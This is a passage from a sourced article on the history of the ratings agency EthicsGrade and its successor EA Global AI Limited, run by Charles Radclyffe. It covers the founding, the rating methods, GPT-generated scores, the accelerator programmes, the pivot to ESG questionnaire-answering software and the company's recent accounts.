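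It is unclear whether the article influenced any of this. The University of Bath's record of the article by Radclyffe and colleagues shows 44 citations, so other researchers have noticed it, but a citation can mean very little. The 2024 review, for example, simply lists the article next to ALTAI in its conclusion.

### Shorter writing

Besides his blog, dataPHILOSOPHER, Radclyffe wrote a column for *Forbes* and an article for the Payments Association, a trade body for payments companies.

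Radclyffe contributed to *Stories from 2045*, a collection of short stories about life after machines have taken over much of today's work. Wikipedia's entry on Calum Chace, who writes about AI, lists him as the editor. The book came out in January 2019, a few months after Radclyffe joined Fidelity International, and shares its theme with his 2017 TEDx talk on automation.

The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists Radclyffe and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden among the book's contributors. According to its description, the book has twice as many positive stories as negative ones, and its proceeds go to a charity that promotes discussion of the future of work. A search did not find the title of Radclyffe's story or whether it was one of the positive ones.

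## Company records: from EthicsGrade to EA

EthicsGrade opened around the time Radclyffe left Fidelity International in February 2020. It mainly rated companies' digital governance for about three years, then moved into software that answers questionnaires. Most accounts of this period come from the company itself, through press releases, interviews and start-up rankings.

### When EthicsGrade began, and who founded it

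Sources date EthicsGrade's founding between 2019 and March 2020. TechRound's *EthicsGrade*, a 2023 ranking entry, gives 2019, as does TechRound's *EthicsAnswer*, an undated entry with much of the same wording. But Radclyffe told TechRound in his interview, "We started in February 2020", and The Org lists him as chief executive from March 2020.

February 2020 is the better founding date for EthicsGrade, because Radclyffe gave it himself and it fits the end of his job at Fidelity International. If he had founded the ratings agency in 2019, he would have done so while still working for an asset manager, and no source describes that. He may have had the idea in 2019 and begun trading after he left Fidelity.

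The number of founders is also uncertain. The TechRound interview calls Radclyffe "founder", and the EthicsAnswer entry names nobody else, but IPE, A-Team Insight and London Tech Week all describe him as a co-founder. Only TechRound's 2023 entry names a second founder. It lists Will Llewelyn beside Radclyffe under "Founders", although its text credits Radclyffe alone. Llewelyn probably was a co-founder, since the company presumably supplied the entry. A search found no other source on Llewelyn's role in the company.

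Filings at Companies House, the UK's company register, would normally settle such questions, but a search found none for EthicsGrade from 2019 or 2020. The earliest record found is for the company Radclyffe runs now, which was incorporated on 17 November 2021 according to Endole's *Ea Global Ai Limited*, a commercial copy of the register's data from December 2025.

EthicsGrade had been trading for well over a year by then, so it must have operated at first through another company or without one. Radclyffe called himself "Partner" in 2021, and The Org's second entry gives "Managing Partner", so it may have begun as a partnership, though some limited companies use those titles too.

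The link between EthicsGrade and EA Global AI Limited is likely but unproven. Endole lists a certificate of change of name dated 9 December 2024 but does not show the earlier name. That name may well have been EthicsGrade or EthicsAnswer, since the chief executive and the technology carried over. But EA Global AI Limited could also be a separate company that took over EthicsGrade's software.

### How the ratings worked

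EthicsGrade usually called its subject corporate digital responsibility, or CDR. It looked at how well companies guarded against cyberattacks, how their algorithms affected people, and how much energy their hardware used and waste it produced. In his interview with A-Team Insight, Radclyffe cited as harmful the algorithm that calculated British school grades when the pandemic stopped pupils sitting exams.

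EthicsGrade's software first gathered what a company had already published. The company could then add information of its own, and EthicsGrade calculated the score. Anyone could read a company's report for free after answering a short questionnaire about their relationship with that company, which also asked whether they cared more about bees or dolphins. The replies helped EthicsGrade judge which risks were material and choose the roughly 20 questions it then sent the company.

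This was an inexpensive way to hear from people outside the company, but visitors to a ratings website are unlikely to be typical of the people a company affects. For example, a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm would probably never see the questionnaire.

Radclyffe told TechRound that EthicsGrade put its headline data in the public domain in 2020, which he said most agencies did not do. He wanted consumers, journalists and academics to be able to compare companies such as Toyota and Tesla. Financial institutions could import more detailed assessments directly into their own databases.

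Figures for EthicsGrade's coverage vary widely. It evaluated more than 280 companies at the time of the TechRound interview, while A-Team Insight put the number at around 3,000. Finextra's *EthicsGrade utilises ChatGPT to firm up ESG ratings* (2023), a press release, refers to analyst research on about 300 companies and a "complete universe" of 3,600. Most likely, analysts researched a few hundred companies and software estimated scores for the rest. Buckley, the EthicsGrade analyst, told The Fintech Times that the platform used predictive modelling to determine scores, which gives this explanation some support. Investors would need to know which kind of score they were buying, because an estimate is weaker evidence than research into the company itself.

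EthicsGrade also sold advice, which created a possible conflict of interest. LHoFT's *Catapult Kickstarter* (2021), a list of start-ups on a training programme in Luxembourg, describes it as offering "health check, benchmarking, and audit services" to help clients set up bodies such as AI ethics boards. EthicsGrade's ratings checked whether companies had such boards, so a company marked down for lacking one could have paid EthicsGrade to help set one up. No source found shows that a rated company did this, or that a grade changed as a result.

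### Scores and reports from GPT

In April 2023 EthicsGrade began using OpenAI's language model, GPT, in its ratings. According to the Finextra release, which EthicsGrade wrote and Finextra published without editing, the agency held more than 1,000 data points on each company it had graded. GPT extracted information from company websites and long documents, and produced reports explaining the scores. The new platform went live on 27 April with the roughly 300 companies that analysts had researched, and EthicsGrade planned to extend it to all 3,600 by the end of the year.

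According to the release, the system would produce numerical scores as well as reports, but it is unclear whether the scores would come from GPT or from a formula. This matters for a rating because a language model, unlike a formula, may give different scores each time it runs on the same data.

EthicsGrade published four sample results:

| Company | Score | Grade | One gap in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
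| Apple | 65.49 | C | No sign of a body that could veto projects on ethical grounds |
| Wells Fargo | 59.22 | D | No sign of monitoring for its statement of core values |
| HSBC | 56.52 | D | No sign of a review mechanism for its data ethics framework |
| TikTok | 32.03 | NR | No sign of processes to reduce bias in data |

The release does not explain "NR". It usually means "not rated", which would be odd for a company with a score.

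Most of the criticisms in the summaries concern things EthicsGrade looked for and did not find. A bank with an effective but confidential ethics committee could therefore look the same as a bank with none. The scores partly measure disclosure, which is reasonable because investors and customers cannot check what companies keep secret. But giving scores to two decimal places suggests more precision than this kind of evidence allows.

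The samples also reflect Radclyffe's own ideas. The summaries for Wells Fargo and TikTok both note the lack of a clear separation between digital ethics and regulatory compliance, the distinction he and Nodell drew in 2020. A company could therefore lose marks for handling ethical questions through its compliance department, even if it handled them well. It is also hard to explain why HSBC's summary credits the bank for acknowledging Pride month, which has little to do with how a bank governs technology.

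Radclyffe acknowledged the irony of using AI to rate companies on AI. He said that people remained closely involved and that EthicsGrade had a content moderation policy. The release gives no figure for how often GPT misread a document or missed a company's published policy.

### Accelerators

EthicsGrade joined three programmes for young companies in 2021 and 2022. The organisers' own announcements confirm two of them and probably the third.

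The Luxembourg programme ran from 1 to 25 June 2021. LHoFT, a foundation that supports financial technology, picked ten firms from 107 applications. Five of the ten could receive up to €50,000 each from the Luxembourg government, but a search did not establish whether EthicsGrade was one of them. EthicsGrade said it was building a detector for "watermelons", companies that look green on the outside but turn out not to be.

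Later that year Radclyffe was one of 11 entrepreneurs in a mentoring programme called Milestone Makers, according to the Nasdaq Entrepreneurial Center (2021). This is probably what the company's TechRound entries call Nasdaq's "ESG-focussed accelerator programme". "ESG-focussed" is a loose description, since the programme's theme was the United Nations goal of decent work and economic growth, and the other participants' businesses included a freelance marketplace and several coding schools.

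In 2022 EthicsGrade joined the Future of Finance Accelerator, a programme run by the investment business Techstars and the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Techstars chose ten companies from more than 300 applicants, according to Finextra's *Ten new startups join the 2022 Future of Finance Accelerator* (2022). The companies spent three months in Amsterdam with mentors and investors, and the programme ended with a presentation day on 8 December. Techstars offered the companies funding, but no source found gives the amount EthicsGrade received.

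The Amsterdam programme may explain why Grady described EthicsGrade as "headquartered in Amsterdam" in March 2023, although the Luxembourg and Techstars lists both give its country as the UK. In a 2021 piece for *INNOVATE Bristol & Bath*, Radclyffe called the company "spiritually rooted" in that region, with a team spread from California to Poland. He told TechRound that he had not met half the team in person.

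### From asking questions to answering them

EthicsGrade graded companies from public sources, then invited them to supply private data through a survey platform, InsideView. According to TechRound's 2023 entry, EthicsGrade received too little of this data to extend its ratings across wider ESG issues.

Radclyffe had earlier given A-Team Insight a more positive account, saying that sending only the most relevant questions brought "a very good response rate", but he gave no figure. The rate may have been good among a small number of companies. The later account is more believable because it includes an admission of failure, and the company changed its business as a result.

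InsideView already contained much of what became the new product. EthicsGrade had about 300 possible questions, and its prediction software picked the 60 most relevant to each company. The software then filled in likely answers, so staff only had to check and correct them. Radclyffe mentioned 20 questions to A-Team Insight, not 60, and the two figures may describe different versions of the survey.

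But the sustainability officers EthicsGrade consulted wanted relief from surveys rather than a better survey. A-Team Insight's *EthicsAnswer Creates ESG-Trained AI to Ease Disclosure Pain* reports that some companies had hired people solely to complete ESG disclosures. Buckley asked readers to imagine spending two days on a form, then finding another in the inbox. Even a shorter EthicsGrade survey would have added to this work, so EthicsGrade offered to help companies complete the surveys they received from others.

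The first version, MagicAnswer, was available in 2023. A user pasted in a survey question and received a predicted answer with supporting evidence and a confidence rating. The user then checked the answer and copied it into the form. The next version, EthicsAnswer, could process a whole survey at once. It supplied word-for-word extracts from the company's reports, with page references, and let users save answers for later surveys. Its language model was trained on more than 46,000 public sustainability documents so that it would correctly interpret terms such as "scope", which in an ESG survey usually refers to a category of emissions.

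By December 2024 the product was called EA and covered much more than ESG. According to Floww, it handled tenders, requests for information and due diligence questionnaires, which buyers and investors send to check a company before a deal. EA uses a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a client's documents and a language model writes an answer from them. EA also uses a graph, which maps how pieces of information relate to each other. The client's experts can then review and approve each answer.

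These steps changed who the customer was. EthicsGrade had sold investors its judgement of companies, whereas EA sells companies a quicker way to answer questions from investors and others. A supplier of form-filling software has a reason to keep those companies happy, while a ratings agency has a reason to look for what they would prefer to leave out.

The company has presented the new product as a continuation of its old aim. TechRound's 2023 entry says that uncovering watermelons first required fixing the problem of answering information requests. This is partly reasonable, because investors cannot judge a company that is too busy to reply. But software that draws its answers from a company's own documents does not show whether those documents are honest. If a manufacturer's sustainability report leaves out its most polluting factory, an answer based on the report will leave it out too,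 even if the page reference is accurate.

Buckley told A-Team Insight that the tool involved "no greenwashing" because it relied on existing evidence and did not try to present facts in the most pleasing way. This is a fair defence against the charge that the software invents claims, provided someone checks the answers, but it does not address misleading source documents. The company's emphasis has since shifted. TechRound's *EA Global AI Limited*, its most recent ranking entry, says the AI must follow customers' internal rules and use "approved language". Large companies have legitimate reasons to want this, such as avoiding contradictory statements to different investors, but it also gives them more control over how they present their record.

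### EA's present position

Radclyffe is chief executive of EA Global AI Limited, according to TechRound's latest entry, which mentions a 2025 ranking and so was written in 2025 or later. The entry places the company in Cardiff, but Endole lists its registered office as Chepstow since 1 April 2025 and Newport before that. A registered office is only a legal address, so the staff may work in Cardiff.

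Kasia Kołodziejczyk is co-founder and chief operating officer, according to Floww's December 2024 profile. She was a physiotherapist in professional sport before she moved into technology, and she leads EA's data and engineering work. She joined the team in 2021, at least a year after EthicsGrade began, so she is better described as a co-founder of EA than of the original ratings agency. The profile does not mention Llewelyn.

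Innovation Zero's event listing *EA Global* (2025) advertises the same questionnaire work, along with a service that compares a company's reporting with frameworks such as the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive to find what is missing. This service is the closest EA comes to EthicsGrade's old business because it measures a company against a standard, but here the company orders the assessment for its own use.

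EA says its users complete ESG submissions up to 90% faster and spend 66% less time responding to requests for proposals. A 90% saving would cut Buckley's two-day form to just over an hour and a half, assuming eight-hour working days. But 90% is the best case, and neither TechRound nor Floww explains how EA measured the saving or whether it includes staff time spent checking answers.

There is also little evidence of demand. EA told Floww that it ran pilot programmes with 18 organisations in 2024, but did not say how many became paying customers. TechRound's latest entry says EA is one of only two AI products that Heineken's IT department has approved, and that it has clients in construction, software and finance. A search found no statement from Heineken.

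The accounts suggest a small company under financial pressure. Endole's summary covers the 18 months to 29 May 2025:

- **Staff:** seven employees, down from 12.
- **Cash:** £4,570, down from about £10,450.
- **Net liabilities:** £828,500, up from about £533,700.

Start-ups often owe more than they own while developing a product, and some of the debt may be to investors who expect to convert it into shares. The summary does not name the lenders or give the company's turnover. Even so, the cash would not have covered a month's wages for seven full-time staff on the minimum wage. The company was still active in December 2025, with 57 shareholders. Radclyffe was one of two "people with significant control", which usually means holding more than a quarter of the shares or votes.

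A search found no relevant news of EA from later in 2026. It is also unclear whether EthicsGrade still publishes ratings. Buckley said in 2023 that all its grades and research were public on its website, but no later source found confirms that they are still there or have been updated.
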